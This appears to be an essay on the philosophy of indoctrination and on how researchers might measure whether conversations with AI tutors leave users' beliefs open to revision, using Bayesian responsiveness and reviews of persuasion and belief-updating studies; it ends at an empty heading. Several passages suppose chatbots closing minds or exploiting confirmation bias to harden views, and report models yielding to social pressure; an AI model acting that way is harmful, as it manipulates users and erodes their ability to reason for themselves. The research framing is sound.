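# Measuring Whether Talking to an AI Leaves People's Beliefs Open to Revision

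## What does it mean to say that teaching has closed a mind?

Most philosophers of education now use "indoctrination" to mean teaching that passes on beliefs and in doing so damages the learner's ability to reconsider them. Philosophers disagree about whether teaching becomes indoctrination because of its content, its method, the teacher's intention, or its outcome, meaning the state in which it leaves the learner. On the outcome view, a tutor with good intentions, sound methods and true lessons may still have indoctrinated a pupil, so we have to examine the pupil to find out.

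The outcome view has a practical use now that people learn from chatbots, argue with them and sometimes change their minds afterwards. If the view is right, whether such a conversation has left the new belief open to revision is a fact about the person that might be measurable. To measure it, we first need to know fairly exactly what a closed mind is.

### Why look at the learner

The other theories, which define indoctrination by content, method or intention, each have trouble with particular cases. Ranalli points out in *Indoctrination* that if teaching an ideology always counts as indoctrination, then so does ordinary civic education, which promotes democracy. Method is also an unreliable test because, as Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena observed in a 2009 chapter, flagrant indoctrinators often argue. Religious and political instruction commonly includes the stock arguments against heresy,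 so pupils learn to rebut objections that they have never taken seriously. A teacher who intends to indoctrinate may only provoke resistance. Dahlbeck (2021), in *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines*, concludes that content, method and intention can be good signs of indoctrination but that none of them guarantees a closed mind.

The point about method matters for chatbots because they produce arguments fluently. A transcript may show a chatbot giving reasons, citing evidence and answering every objection even though the user came away with a closed mind.

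William Hare gave an early version of the outcome view in 1979, when he wrote that "to be indoctrinated is to have a closed mind". For Hare, an open-minded person is willing and able to revise what she believes. Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, reviews Hare's formulations and finds that they require a disposition but little competence. Hare gives the example of a man who argues that if it has rained the street is wet, the street is wet, so it has rained. The argument is fallacious, but Hare still counts the man as open-minded if he withdraws it once somebody shows him the flaw.

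On this account, to call someone open-minded is to predict how she would respond to an objection. That disposition doesn't show until something triggers it, just as a glass doesn't show that it is brittle until someone drops it. A researcher therefore has to raise an objection to test people's openness, rather than only ask what they believe or how sure they are.

Callan and Arena define closed-mindedness more tightly. They hold that a person believes something closed-mindedly when she is unable or unwilling to give "due regard" to the available reasons for a contrary belief because she is too emotionally attached to the truth of what she believes. The belief has become part of how she sees herself, so evidence against it threatens her. This kind of closed-mindedness comes in degrees, and people can recover from it. Callan and Arena also note that indoctrinated people may study opposing evidence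 with great care because they want to win converts, even though their belief no longer depends on what they find. The time people spend on counter-arguments, or their skill in discussing them, would therefore be a poor measure of openness.

Siegel does not rule out causes of closed belief other than emotional attachment, and his caution seems right for AI. A student might ignore objections because she assumes the chatbot has already weighed everything, even if she cares little whether the claim is true. A closed belief is therefore better defined without naming a cause, as one whose holder is unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant reasons against it. Under the outcome test, teaching is indoctrination when it produces closed beliefs.

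Callan and Arena argue that closing a learner's mind wrongs her because it violates her autonomy. They hold that people should be free to run their own lives within the limits of other people's rights, and that this includes deciding for themselves what to believe. A teacher who exploits his greater power to instil closed-minded belief violates "the intellectual self-rule that befits rational beings" (quoted in discussion notes from Pomona College). Siegel had earlier compared the indoctrinated person to someone in a straitjacket whose captors have also drugged her so that she does not notice it. If he is right that indoctrinated people don't notice their condition, asking people whether they are open-minded will miss some of the worst cases.

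Not everyone accepts that indoctrination is always bad. Dahlbeck defends some indoctrination as a support for social stability, and answers Siegel that anyone who lives among other people already wears a straitjacket of sorts, since their ideas both restrict and enable ours. Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter?*, defends the standard view against sceptics who think indoctrination impossible, unavoidable or desirable. Measurement is useful on either view, because someone who thinks a little closure healthy still needs to know how much a given tutor produces.

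### Closed or merely credulous

Siegel agrees that the outcome decides the matter, but the outcome he proposes is a "non-evidential" style of belief, in which a person holds a belief without basing it on reasons. Callan and Arena prefer closed-mindedness, partly because it comes in degrees, whereas they treat belief held regardless of the evidence as all-or-nothing. Siegel replies that disregard for evidence also comes in degrees, so this is no reason to prefer either view.

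Their main disagreement is about credulous pupils. Suppose a teacher's methods make his class gullible and lazy, and they believe what he told them without being able to give a reason. Callan and Arena would say that he has given them a different vice but has not indoctrinated them. Siegel admits to "conflicting intuitions" but leans towards calling this indoctrination. He argues that critical thinking would then explain both what education should aim at and what is wrong with indoctrination, but he concedes that this does not settle the question.

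For anyone measuring the effects of AI, more hangs on this than the use of a word. Give the credulous pupil a counter-argument and she will probably change her mind; give her a bad argument the next day and she may change it back. A test that rewarded movement alone would rate her as more open than a careful reader who moved only for the good argument. Khorasanee (2024), in *Being Open-Minded about Open-Mindedness*, has a neat way of putting the difference: the credulous person is partial towards new claims, the closed-minded person is partial against them, and the open-minded person is impartial. A usable measure has to include weak arguments as well as strong ones and check whether people can tell them apart. (How far a strong argument ought to move someone is a further matter, for which probability theory supplies a numerical standard.)

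### How a lesson can close a belief

Callan and Arena trace closure to the learner's emotions, while Ranalli (2022), in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*, traces it to the content of the lesson. On his account, teaching indoctrinates when it produces closed-minded belief through "epistemically insulating content", meaning content that includes the claim that seriously considering the alternatives is itself reprehensible, either morally or intellectually. His introductory essay gives the example of ISIS instructors who teach recruits that it is wrong to disbelieve. The recruits then have labels for counter-evidence before they encounter it. Big Think's *The philosophy of indoctrination and how to fix it* lists some of these labels, including "test of faith" and enemy "propaganda".

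On this account, a lesson can close a mind without being false or ideological, and without bypassing the learner's reason. A teacher can insulate liberal democratic beliefs from revision as effectively as fascist ones.

The idea is attractive for research on AI because such provisos appear in the transcripts, so researchers could count how often a chatbot tells its users that only fools or bigots doubt a claim. The count would not show whether the users' beliefs had closed as a result. Users who were never given such a proviso may also not have remained open, because they can supply one themselves ("I have already checked this with the AI").

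### Unwilling, unable, or uninformed

Heather Battaly, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, defines closed-mindedness as "an unwillingness or inability to engage (seriously) with relevant intellectual options" in "Closed-mindedness and Dogmatism" (*Episteme*, 2018; abstract on her university profile page, *Heather Battaly, Ph.D*). She considers dogmatism one kind of closed-mindedness, the unwillingness to engage with alternatives to what one already believes. She treats whether closed-mindedness is a vice as a separate question.

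Her definition covers both unwillingness and inability to engage, and no single test will detect both. To detect unwillingness, researchers could let people choose, after the lesson, between a good article against what they have just learned and something more pleasant, and record who opens the article. But someone who is unable to engage may open it gladly and get nothing from it. Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* discusses a man whose myopia keeps him from engaging with other options through no fault of his own, and suggests that he is closed-minded even though he isn't wilfully refusing to engage. To find people like him, researchers have to give everyone the argument, perhaps with a reward for accuracy, and see whether they can say what it counts against and how strongly. That test alone would miss people who can engage with the argument but would never have chosen to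 read it.

Khorasanee divides open-mindedness into three steps. An open-minded person doesn't screen out claims because of their source or conclusion, weighs them impartially, and then updates their beliefs accordingly. Someone could do the first two but not the third, admitting that an objection is good without changing their belief.

He also distinguishes closed-mindedness from being badly informed, which can look the same. Suppose a man booking a walking holiday for his friends has fallen for a pretty route and avoids the bad reviews. He is being closed-minded. If a website setting he never noticed had hidden the same reviews, he would be just as badly informed but not closed-minded, because he did none of the screening himself. Many users of AI may be in the second position. A chatbot that never mentions the objections to a claim leaves its users ignorant of them. To test for this, researchers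 can tell users the objections. If the users then take them seriously, their minds were open, and the chatbot's fault was teaching one side, not closing their minds.

### One belief, one subject, or a whole cast of mind

When people say that a mind has closed, they may mean only that a belief has. A student who learns from an AI tutor that raising the minimum wage costs jobs may stop listening to objections to that claim but still be willing to argue about trade or taxation. She may instead come to treat every critic of the textbook model as a crank and stop listening to objections anywhere in economics. Or she may come to dislike reconsidering anything.

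The literature does not agree on what a closed mind is. Hare describes a trait of the person, while Callan and Arena define closed-minded belief in a particular proposition, though they also discuss how deep and broad closure can be. Raimondi (2021), in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination*, thinks indoctrination instils something wider than any belief, a defective pattern of responding to reasons.

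Each target needs its own evidence. Presenting counter-evidence on the minimum wage would show whether that one belief has closed. Testing whether a person's mind has closed on economics as a whole would require claims the tutor never touched. Questionnaires on open-mindedness are meant to measure the general disposition, and a single conversation could well close one belief without changing anyone's score. It is probably most useful to start with the single belief, since a short exchange with a chatbot is more likely to close a belief than to change a person's general disposition.

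A closed mind is also easy to confuse with a firm belief. Suppose two neighbours are both certain that the pharmacy on the corner shuts at six. A friend tells them that it now stays open until eight and has a new sign on the door. One neighbour walks over, reads the sign and changes her mind. The other replies that the friend always gets these things wrong, and stays at home. Before they heard the news, both would have reported the same credence (the probability that a person gives to a claim), close to 100 per cent, so comparing their credences would not have shown which of them was open to changing their mind.

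A weak belief can also be closed to revision. A man may think it only 60 per cent likely that his herbal remedy helps and still leave the room when his sister brings up the clinical trials. So a high credence after a conversation with an AI is no evidence by itself that a belief is closed, and a modest one gives little reassurance that it is open.

### Beliefs that ought not to stay open

One might object that some questions are settled. Few people want a child to treat seven times eight as an open question, or a history class to treat the Holocaust as a matter of opinion. Ranalli sets out the case for closing minds on such questions. A teacher who stages a serious discussion of Holocaust denial misleads the class into thinking that informed people are divided, and pupils who believe dogmatically that the Earth is round, without having met the flat-Earth arguments, seem unharmed. A theory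 that equates indoctrination with dogmatism may therefore imply that some indoctrination is harmless. Battaly goes further in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, arguing that closed-mindedness becomes a virtue in epistemically hostile environments.

Openness is best understood as sensitivity to good reasons, which does not require doubt. In *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, Standley (2025) wants students to be ready to revise their beliefs "should the available evidence demand it", so an open-minded student can keep a belief when faced with a bad argument. A woman who is certain that seven eights are fifty-six can be open about it if she would listen to someone who found a real flaw in the sum, even though nobody can find one. A historian with no doubt that the Holocaust happened will correct the date of a deportation when a newly discovered record requires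 it, and can explain what is wrong with the deniers' arguments.

This answers most of the objection, but not the case of someone who refuses to read the denialist pamphlet at all. Khorasanee discusses a similar case, a Democratic senator who leaves a report favourable to Donald Trump unread, and calls the refusal closed-minded but says it may be justified, given limited time and the risk of being misled. Battaly's definition leaves room to say that the pamphlet is not a relevant option, but Ranalli notes that philosophers disagree about what makes an option relevant. Some ask whether it is objectively likely to be true, others whether the believer has good reason to think it likely. Test designers can avoid much of this problem by choosing claims against which good evidence exists, since we can't learn anything about a tutor from a pupil's refusal to change her mind about arithmetic.

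In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk*, on the Blog of the APA, the political philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel raises a deeper worry about the outcome criterion, which judges teaching by whether it leaves students closed-minded. She asks what it would mean for seven-year-olds to be suitably open-minded about the flag on their classroom wall, when their schooling is still building the capacity that the test presupposes. She also thinks the criterion is not neutral. Closed-minded attachment to individual liberty would raise much less suspicion than closed-minded religious devotion, so anyone who applies the criterion brings in judgements about content. Finally, she doubts that anyone could trace all the influences on each student, or that the same lesson affects every student alike.

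She seems to be right about young children, and an outcome test is safer with adolescents and adults. Her point about neutrality applies most to moral and political ideals and much less to factual claims where the evidence is reasonably clear. Tracing influences is easier than she suggests. If researchers randomly assign learners to tutors, family and community will on average affect both groups equally, so there is no need to trace each learner's history. But averages can hide a minority whose minds the lesson has closed, and her remark that lessons affect students differently is a good reason to look at individuals as well.

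### Testing the effects of an AI without settling its intentions

Theories that rest on the teacher's intention are hard to apply when the teacher is a language model, because one would first have to decide whether the model intends anything and, if so, what. The outcome test does not depend on this because it examines the learner. It still requires a comparison, because a user's belief may have been closed before the conversation.

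Philosophers who work on human schools had already made indoctrination depend less on an individual's purpose. Taylor (2017), in *Indoctrination and social context*, describes it as a system of teaching in which people with authority help to produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. John White replied that indoctrination does require an intention to prevent reflection, but that those who run the system usually hold it, so the classroom teacher may be as much a victim as the pupils. With an AI tutor, one could ask whether the developer or the school that bought it had such an intention. That question concerns responsibility, and it arises only once somebody has shown that pupils' minds did close. Ranalli (2025), in *The Philosophy of Indoctrination*, now lists technological systems among the sources of indoctrination and allows that closure may come about "by accident or by design". He also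 takes a stronger position than in his introductory essay, holding that indoctrination always harms people, even when their resulting beliefs are true.

For Raimondi, indoctrination requires a manipulator who wants the defective pattern because it suits him. Yet she finds that the same pattern arises spontaneously in echo chambers and in what she calls sticky beliefs. On her view, a chatbot that closed minds without anyone wanting it to would not be indoctrinating its users, but they would be in the condition that indoctrination produces. A test would look for that condition.

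A few writers have begun to apply the word "indoctrination" to language models. In *Illumination or Indoctrination?*, a paper for the information-systems conference AMCIS, Reimers and Guo (2026) reproduce and comment on their conversation with Google's Gemini, in which indoctrination through the use of such models for research came up as a possible and so far undescribed problem. They disagree about whether it is a necessary consequence of that use. They mean the paper chiefly as an alert, though it takes first steps towards saying under what conditions the worry would hold. The conversation cannot show whether anyone's beliefs became harder to revise, because nobody recorded what a group of users believed beforehand or presented them with counter-evidence later. The business school IMD takes a more political line in *Beware the AI indoctrination engines*, warning that AI systems could exploit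 confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already thinks, by selecting content that hardens a user's half-formed views. This mechanism is plausible, which is a reason to test it experimentally.

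## How much should an open-minded person change their mind?

Raising an objection shows whether a person's belief changes, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much the belief should have changed. Someone whose confidence drops from 90 to 85 per cent may be stubborn if the objection was strong, or gullible if it was weak. Bayes' rule provides a standard by calculating how confident a person should be after seeing some evidence, based on her confidence beforehand and the strength of the evidence.

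### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose that after an AI tutor teaches a class about water pollution, the pupils are 90 per cent sure that the village pond is clean. They dip a test strip into the pond and it turns red. These strips turn red in 80 per cent of polluted ponds and 20 per cent of clean ones. How sure should the pupils now be that the pond is clean?

Out of a hundred ponds that look as promising as this one, ninety would be clean and ten polluted. The strip would turn red in 18 of the clean ponds and 8 of the polluted ones, so 18 of the 26 ponds with a red strip, or 69 per cent, would be clean. The pupils should still think the pond is probably clean, but be much less confident than before.

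The same sum is quicker in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 90 per cent is odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is false than if it is true, here 80 divided by 20, or 4. Bayes' rule then says:

odds after = odds before ÷ likelihood ratio

Nine divided by four gives odds of 2.25 to 1, which is 69 per cent again. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it should not change the pupils' belief. If clean ponds smell as often as polluted ones, a passer-by who says the pond smells has told the pupils nothing about pollution.

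Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper on forecasting with language models, uses the rule in this form, starting from the log-odds of the initial belief and adding a log likelihood ratio for each new observation. On this scale, a given piece of evidence moves everyone the same distance, wherever they start. In percentage points, the distance depends on the starting belief, and much of the trouble in judging open-mindedness comes from forgetting this.

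### Responsiveness and selectivity

Responsiveness is the change a person makes on meeting counter-evidence divided by the change the evidence warrants, with both measured in log-odds:

responsiveness = (log-odds before − log-odds after) ÷ log of the likelihood ratio

A value of 1 means that the person changed her belief exactly as much as she should have, and 0 means that she didn't change it at all. A value above 1 means that she overreacted, and a negative value means that she became more confident in the claim after seeing evidence against it.

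Priya and Tom both start at 90 per cent and both see the red strip. Priya falls to 70 per cent. Her log-odds drop by 1.35 where the evidence warranted 1.39, a responsiveness of about 0.97. Tom falls to 89 per cent and scores about 0.08. Their classmate Nadia has seen a laboratory report on the pond and starts at 99 per cent, or odds of 99 to 1. The strip should divide her odds by four, to nearly 25 to 1, so she should fall only to about 96 per cent. Sam has no opinion and starts at 50 per cent. He should fall to 20 per cent but stops at 40.

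| Pupil | Before | After | Fall in points | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 90% | 70% | 20 | 0.97 |
| Tom | 90% | 89% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Nadia | 99% | 96% | 3 | 1.02 |
| Sam | 50% | 40% | 10 | 0.29 |

Nadia changed her belief as much as the evidence warranted, while Sam made less than a third of the change he should have made. Judging them by raw point changes would put Nadia next to Tom and make Sam look fairly open, because that measure can't distinguish well-founded confidence from closed-mindedness.

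In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people gave their stance on an issue before and after reading three social media comments. Their initial stance had a large effect on how much they changed, while demographic and personality traits had little. The paper treats the effect of initial stance as logical, since someone at the top of the scale can only move down, and three comments are little information compared with everything a person already knows.

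Responsiveness alone is not enough. Lena, a fifth pupil, also starts at 90 per cent and falls to exactly 69 when the strip turns red, which is a perfect score. By the next day she has gone back to 90, and when the passer-by remarks on the smell she falls to 69 again, which makes her pliable rather than open. The smell has no responsiveness score, because calculating one would mean dividing by the log of 1, which is 0. A tester therefore has to compare her reactions to the strip and the smell directly. Selectivity is changing one's mind more for strong counter-evidence than for weak. If Priya ignores the smell, the difference between her two changes is 1.35 in log-odds, while Lena's is zero.

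With several pieces of evidence of varying strength, a researcher could plot each person's actual changes in belief against the warranted ones. Priya's line would rise at about 45 degrees, Tom's would lie flat along the bottom, and Lena's would be just as flat but much higher up. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) does something similar with participants' judgments of how well an AI performs grammar, travel and visual tasks. It calculates the Bayesian change in belief for every trial, then estimates how steeply the observed changes rise with it, both for the group and for each participant, with a slope of 1 as the Bayesian reference.

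Small reporting errors near the ends of the scale cause large changes in log-odds. If Nadia's finger slips and she reports 98 per cent instead of 99, the slip counts as half the change that the red strip warrants. A pupil who reports 100 per cent has infinite odds, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can change her belief. Some people who drag a slider to 100 mean that nothing could change their mind, but probably most mean "very sure". Test designers would do better to pick claims that pupils hold at around 70 to 95 per cent, and to let people near the top answer in odds, such as one chance in a thousand of being wrong.

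### When a small change is right

Tom's 89 per cent looks closed, but there are respectable ways of arriving at it.

He may have known about the red strip. If the tutor mentioned it during the lesson, his 90 per cent already takes it into account, and counting it again would be a mistake. Two pieces of evidence can also overlap only partly, as when two newspapers report the same press release. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that simply multiplying the ratios of observations that depend on one another over-counts the evidence. A tester can guard against this by asking people beforehand what they have heard or, better, by producing new evidence after the lesson.

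A belief may also rest on so much experience that one more observation should hardly change it, particularly if the belief is about how often something happens. Suppose two people expect a chatbot to get 60 per cent of grammar questions right, one because she has seen it answer 3 out of 5 correctly and the other because he has seen it answer 60 out of 100. It then gets one wrong. She should lower her estimate to 50 per cent, and he should lower his only to about 59. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* estimates how much experience each participant's belief rests on by asking what they would expect after one more success and after one more failure. A test of tutors could use the same method.

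Or Tom may distrust the strips. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that the packet has expired, and that expired strips turn red half the time whatever the water is like. His likelihood ratio is then about 1.9 instead of 4, and his confidence should fall to 83 per cent. A tester who assumed a ratio of 4 would score his responsiveness at 0.45, even though he reasoned correctly.

One remedy is to use people's own estimates. In a 2019 study, Cao and colleagues asked participants how likely a claim was, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or if it were false. They used these answers to calculate how likely each person should think the claim was after seeing the evidence, and compared that with the person's actual conclusion. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which repeats the study with language models, reports that people's conclusions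 were close to those implied by their own answers, but that the difference was statistically significant.

But this makes it easy for a closed-minded person to justify not changing his mind. If Tom sees the red strip and declares that strips turn red in clean ponds just as often as in polluted ones, his own likelihood ratio becomes 1, and he is right not to move. Yet his closed-mindedness may lie in that estimate. The tester can make this harder by asking pupils for their estimates before anyone dips the strip. She can also show some pupils a strip that stays white, which is four times as likely in a clean pond and should raise their credence that the pond is clean from 90 to 97 per cent. Someone who honestly distrusts the strips won't be moved by a white one either, so pupils who trust white strips but doubt red ones must have some other reason for their doubt.

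### Rebuttals given in advance

A good tutor prepares pupils for objections. Suppose that a week before the test, a tutor explained that these strips also react to a harmless alga, and that the village pond is full of it. If that is true, the strip would have turned red whether or not the pond was polluted, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a pupil who stays at 90 per cent is right to do so. Suppose another tutor said that people who call the pond polluted are cranks who want to stop the fishing, and her pupils also stay at 90 per cent. Both classes score zero, so their responses to the strip alone do not distinguish them.

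A sound rebuttal gives pupils a reason to think one piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. They can check that reason, and it doesn't weaken any other evidence. The remark about cranks lowers the likelihood ratio they assign to anything a critic might produce, including evidence that nobody has gathered yet. This is close to what Ranalli calls epistemically insulating content, though a pupil taught to think critics unreliable may ignore them without thinking it wrong to listen.

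Distrusting a source can be a good reason to reject its claims, for example if a firm selling water filters paid for the leaflet. It can even be reasonable to trust someone less because they have said something very improbable. Distrust becomes a problem when disagreement is the only sign of unreliability that pupils have learned to look for, because then they will not listen to a critic until the critic stops disagreeing.

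So a tester needs evidence that the rebuttal does not answer. She could give both classes a laboratory culture, which the alga does not affect. She could also tell them that the alga died off over the winter, which removes the reason for ignoring the strip. Pupils who learned the rebuttal as a reason should change their confidence in response to the culture. After they hear that the alga died off, their confidence should fall to about 69 per cent, as if they had never heard the rebuttal. Pupils who learned to dismiss critics will probably keep the same confidence in both cases.

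This test would miss a tutor who gave sound rebuttals to the three weakest objections and never mentioned the others. Her pupils would be badly informed and overconfident, but not closed-minded.

### How people actually update

Ordinary people depart from Bayes' rule a good deal, even when no one has tried to close their minds. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* ("data-generating process", the way the information comes about), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each. Participants used a slider to estimate the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. A bonus scheme rewarded honest probabilities. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

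The assistant said "Under 21" for 70 per cent of the people who were under 21 and 17.5 per cent of those who were over, so this advice had a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the red strip. When participants who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 90 per cent or more received this advice, their average estimate fell from 97.6 to 77.6 per cent. Bayes' rule would have lowered an estimate of 97.6 per cent only to about 91. Participants who began just above 50 per cent moved by about 8 points, while the rule would have lowered their estimates by about 30. Treating each average as one person's estimate gives a responsiveness of about 1.8 at the top of the scale and about 0.2 in the middle.

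Kovach and colleagues offer several possible reasons why people overreacted when they claimed to be most certain. One is that a flat contradiction may lead people to reconsider their first judgement altogether. The typical participant had also looked at the face for four seconds, so the overreaction may not carry over to beliefs that people have had time to settle into, such as a credence of 98 per cent reached after a course of lessons.

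Kovach and colleagues fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule to the data and found that people gave the advice a weight of 0.51, where 1 would be correct. This amounts to treating fourfold evidence as twofold. But this model captured only 42 per cent of the predictable variation in people's answers, while simpler rules, on which people move part of the way towards what the advice implies, captured more than 90 per cent. Under the rule that best combined fit with simplicity, people don't change their credence if they already agree with the advice. If people do update like that, their responsiveness depends heavily on their starting credences, so two groups of pupils can be compared fairly only if they start from similar ones. A score of 0.5 would also not by itself indicate a closed mind, since an untaught person might have scored the same.

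Participants left their belief unchanged in 78.6 per cent of cases, mostly when the advice already agreed with them. Thirty-two people never changed an answer in 160 rounds, although their first guesses were no better than other participants' and the assistant was right 76 per cent of the time. Some of them may have been closed to advice from a machine. Others may have wanted to finish quickly, because leaving the slider alone takes less effort than moving it. A test of openness has to give people a reason to make that effort, or it will classify bored participants as closed-minded.

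The experiment also raises a serious objection to using Bayes' rule as a yardstick. The rule needs a likelihood ratio, and when people do not know how reliable a source is, there is no single correct one. The assistant and the participant were looking at the same photograph, so its advice may partly have repeated what the participant had already seen. Kovach and colleagues show that without an assumption about this overlap, almost any change of belief is consistent with Bayes' rule for some set of likelihoods. Half the participants were told how often the assistant was right for each age group, but they updated in much the same way as the rest.

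This limits what a researcher can test, but she can still use evidence that is new to everyone and whose strength is known and easy to explain, like the strips. For a contested question such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment, experts would disagree about the likelihood ratio of any given study, so responsiveness could only be measured roughly. Selectivity is easier to measure there, because experts who cannot agree on a number can often still agree that a large trial counts for more than an anecdote.

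Many experiments on AI and belief avoid the problem by describing changes without saying what they should have been. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI's response, and rate them again. They sorted the results into five kinds:

- flips, where people went over to the AI's side (21.0 per cent)
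- reinforcements, where the AI agreed and they became surer (28.7 per cent)
- weakenings, where they kept their view but held it less firmly (9.0 per cent)
- unchanged beliefs (22.1 per cent)
- deviations, where they moved away from the AI's position (19.3 per cent)

Recording weakenings and reinforcements is better than recording only whether people switched sides. But Priya, at 70 per cent, and Tom, at 89 per cent, would both count as weakenings. Recording a reinforcement also doesn't show whether the AI gave the person a new reason or repeated what they already knew.

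Wu and colleagues also varied how the AI expressed itself. Responses with more citations, facts and statistics moved beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position. With the underlying content held the same, neutral wording moved beliefs about 5.8 points further than hedged wording, and emphatic wording moved them about 3.4 points further than hedged wording. Extra facts may well deserve extra weight, and a hedge is some reason to trust an answer less, so these effects are not clearly errors. We can't tell whether they are without knowing how much change was warranted.

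Wu and colleagues found that people with strong initial beliefs moved less than others. This is poor evidence of closed minds, because Bayes' rule predicts roughly this pattern when changes are measured in points. Kovach and colleagues found that people with extreme beliefs moved more than others when advice contradicted them. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues' average includes the many cases where the AI agreed with people, and those who were already nearly certain then had little room to move.

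Wu and colleagues' most useful finding for test design may be that participants misread which side the AI was on in nearly 10 per cent of cases. When the researchers reclassified the answers by the side participants thought it had taken, deviations fell from 19.3 to 12.2 per cent. Some of what looked like defiance was therefore misreading, so a tester should ask people what they think the evidence shows before scoring their reaction to it.

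### Borrowing from tests of language models

Researchers have tested language models for openness more systematically than they have tested the people who use them. Some of these tests use the same standard, Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable models, tested before any training as assistants, update more consistently with the theorem. Researchers could adapt the designs of two other tests for pupils.

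Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, took 107 contested American issues, such as school uniforms and gun control, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon site, along with written arguments for both sides. They asked each model for its position in neutral wording, first with no arguments and then with arguments for one side only, a three-to-one majority for one side, or equal numbers for each. For each arrangement, they measured how much the share of answers on a given side changed, counting the change only if the model's majority answer flipped. They gave a flip on balanced arguments three times the weight of a flip on one-sided ones.

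The five models tested on all the issues scored between 5.2 and 7.1 out of 100 on what Triedman and Shmatikov call "open-mindedness". Some reactions were still large. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, it opposed the Act every time, but adding one argument in favour cut that to 6.7 per cent. Triedman and Shmatikov add that the score measures susceptibility to manipulation and has no right value.

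That caution is justified, because Lena would score higher than Priya. Priya's fall from 90 to 70 per cent would earn nothing, because she still thinks the pond is clean. Someone who reversed her opinion after reading equally good arguments on both sides would earn the most, although balanced arguments give her the least reason to reverse it. A version for people should keep the neutral questions, the shuffled order of arguments and the graded mixtures, but replace the scoring. It would also need questions where some answers are better supported than others, since most of the ProCon questions are matters of opinion.

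*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) is closer to what is needed, because it separates evidence from mere pressure. It has 36 scenarios in which a new fact and a pushy person favour the same conclusion. In one, the question is whether to give antibiotics to a patient whose symptoms could be viral or bacterial. The evidence is a culture that has grown a harmful bacterium and signs of infection in one part of the lung. The pressure comes from a clinic director who says that antibiotics should be prescribed before the holiday. A model that changes its answer after seeing both might be responding to either.

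Guo and Cui therefore ran all four combinations, with a matched control for each factor. The control file replaces the culture with a provisional decision to prescribe that is awaiting a signature, and it contains no new finding. The control for the demand is a director who only asks to hear the outcome. The evidence and pressure favour the claim in half of the scenarios and count against it in the other half, so a model biased towards saying yes gains no advantage.

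The models were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading systems. They do show that a single number can be misleading. When asked for a verdict, Qwen3-8B responded more to evidence than to pressure. When asked what action to recommend, it responded to pressure and, on average, hardly at all to evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, reporting probabilities, tended to move away from whatever the person in the scenario wanted, which Guo and Cui call reactance. When told to resist pressure, Gemma3-12B followed it less but moved more overall, because it now sometimes moved in the opposite direction. When the instructions also told it to update on evidence, it improved, and its response to evidence under pressure rose by about 23 points.

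Guo and Cui conclude that changing less is not the same as updating better. A tutor who warns pupils not to be pushed around, for example, may produce pupils who reject whatever they feel pushed towards, true or false. The seven sets of instructions in BeliefScope could be a model for varying what tutors tell pupils about critics. They include "never change", being careful in general, resisting pressure, and updating on evidence.

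A human version of the pond test would need four groups. One would see the red strip, and another would hear that the rest of the class has given up on the pond, with no new fact about the water. A third would get both, and the last would get neutral versions of each. The tester would record shifts in each direction as well as the net change, so that people who moved against the pressure did not cancel out those who gave in to it. The neutral versions need care, because when Guo and Cui used a control in which the director asked for whatever the case materials supported, the estimated effect of pressure on Qwen's recommended actions vanished.

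BeliefScope has no figure for how far the evidence ought to move someone, which is needed to measure responsiveness. In their simulations, Guo and Cui could not separate a model's uptake of evidence from the strength of that evidence without a record of how strong it was. The strips supply a figure for how far people ought to move, so a version of BeliefScope for people could divide the observed change in belief by it.

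A researcher can put the same question to a fresh copy of a model under all four conditions. No study design allows this with people, because a pupil who has seen the red strip can't then be tested as if she hadn't. Testers would have to compare different pupils on the same claim, which gives only group averages, or test the same pupil on many different claims, which can describe an individual but takes much longer and may teach her what is being tested.

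## Is a belief that lasts a closed belief?

Measuring responsiveness requires evidence of known strength, presented carefully. Waiting a few months and asking people whether they still believe what an AI told them would be much simpler. A closed belief should last that long, because its holder doesn't take reasons against it seriously, and many researchers who study persuasion by AI already follow up with their participants. If lasting beliefs were usually closed, these researchers would already have measured closure without intending to.

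Durability is how much of a belief change remains after a stated time. The usual measure is the retention ratio:

retention ratio = effect at the later date ÷ effect straight after the conversation

The effect is the gap between people who had the conversation and a control group that talked to the AI about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Suppose a chatbot argues for a four-day school week, and support among the people it talked to is then 20 points higher than the control group's on a 100-point scale. If the gap is 8 points a month later, the retention ratio is 8/20, or 0.4. Without a control group, a newspaper campaign that raised everyone's support during that month would look like durable persuasion by the chatbot.

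A ratio of 1 means the effect has not faded, and a ratio above 1 means it has grown. The ratio is unreliable when the immediate effect is small, because dividing by a small and uncertain number gives a very uncertain result.

### The people who do not come back

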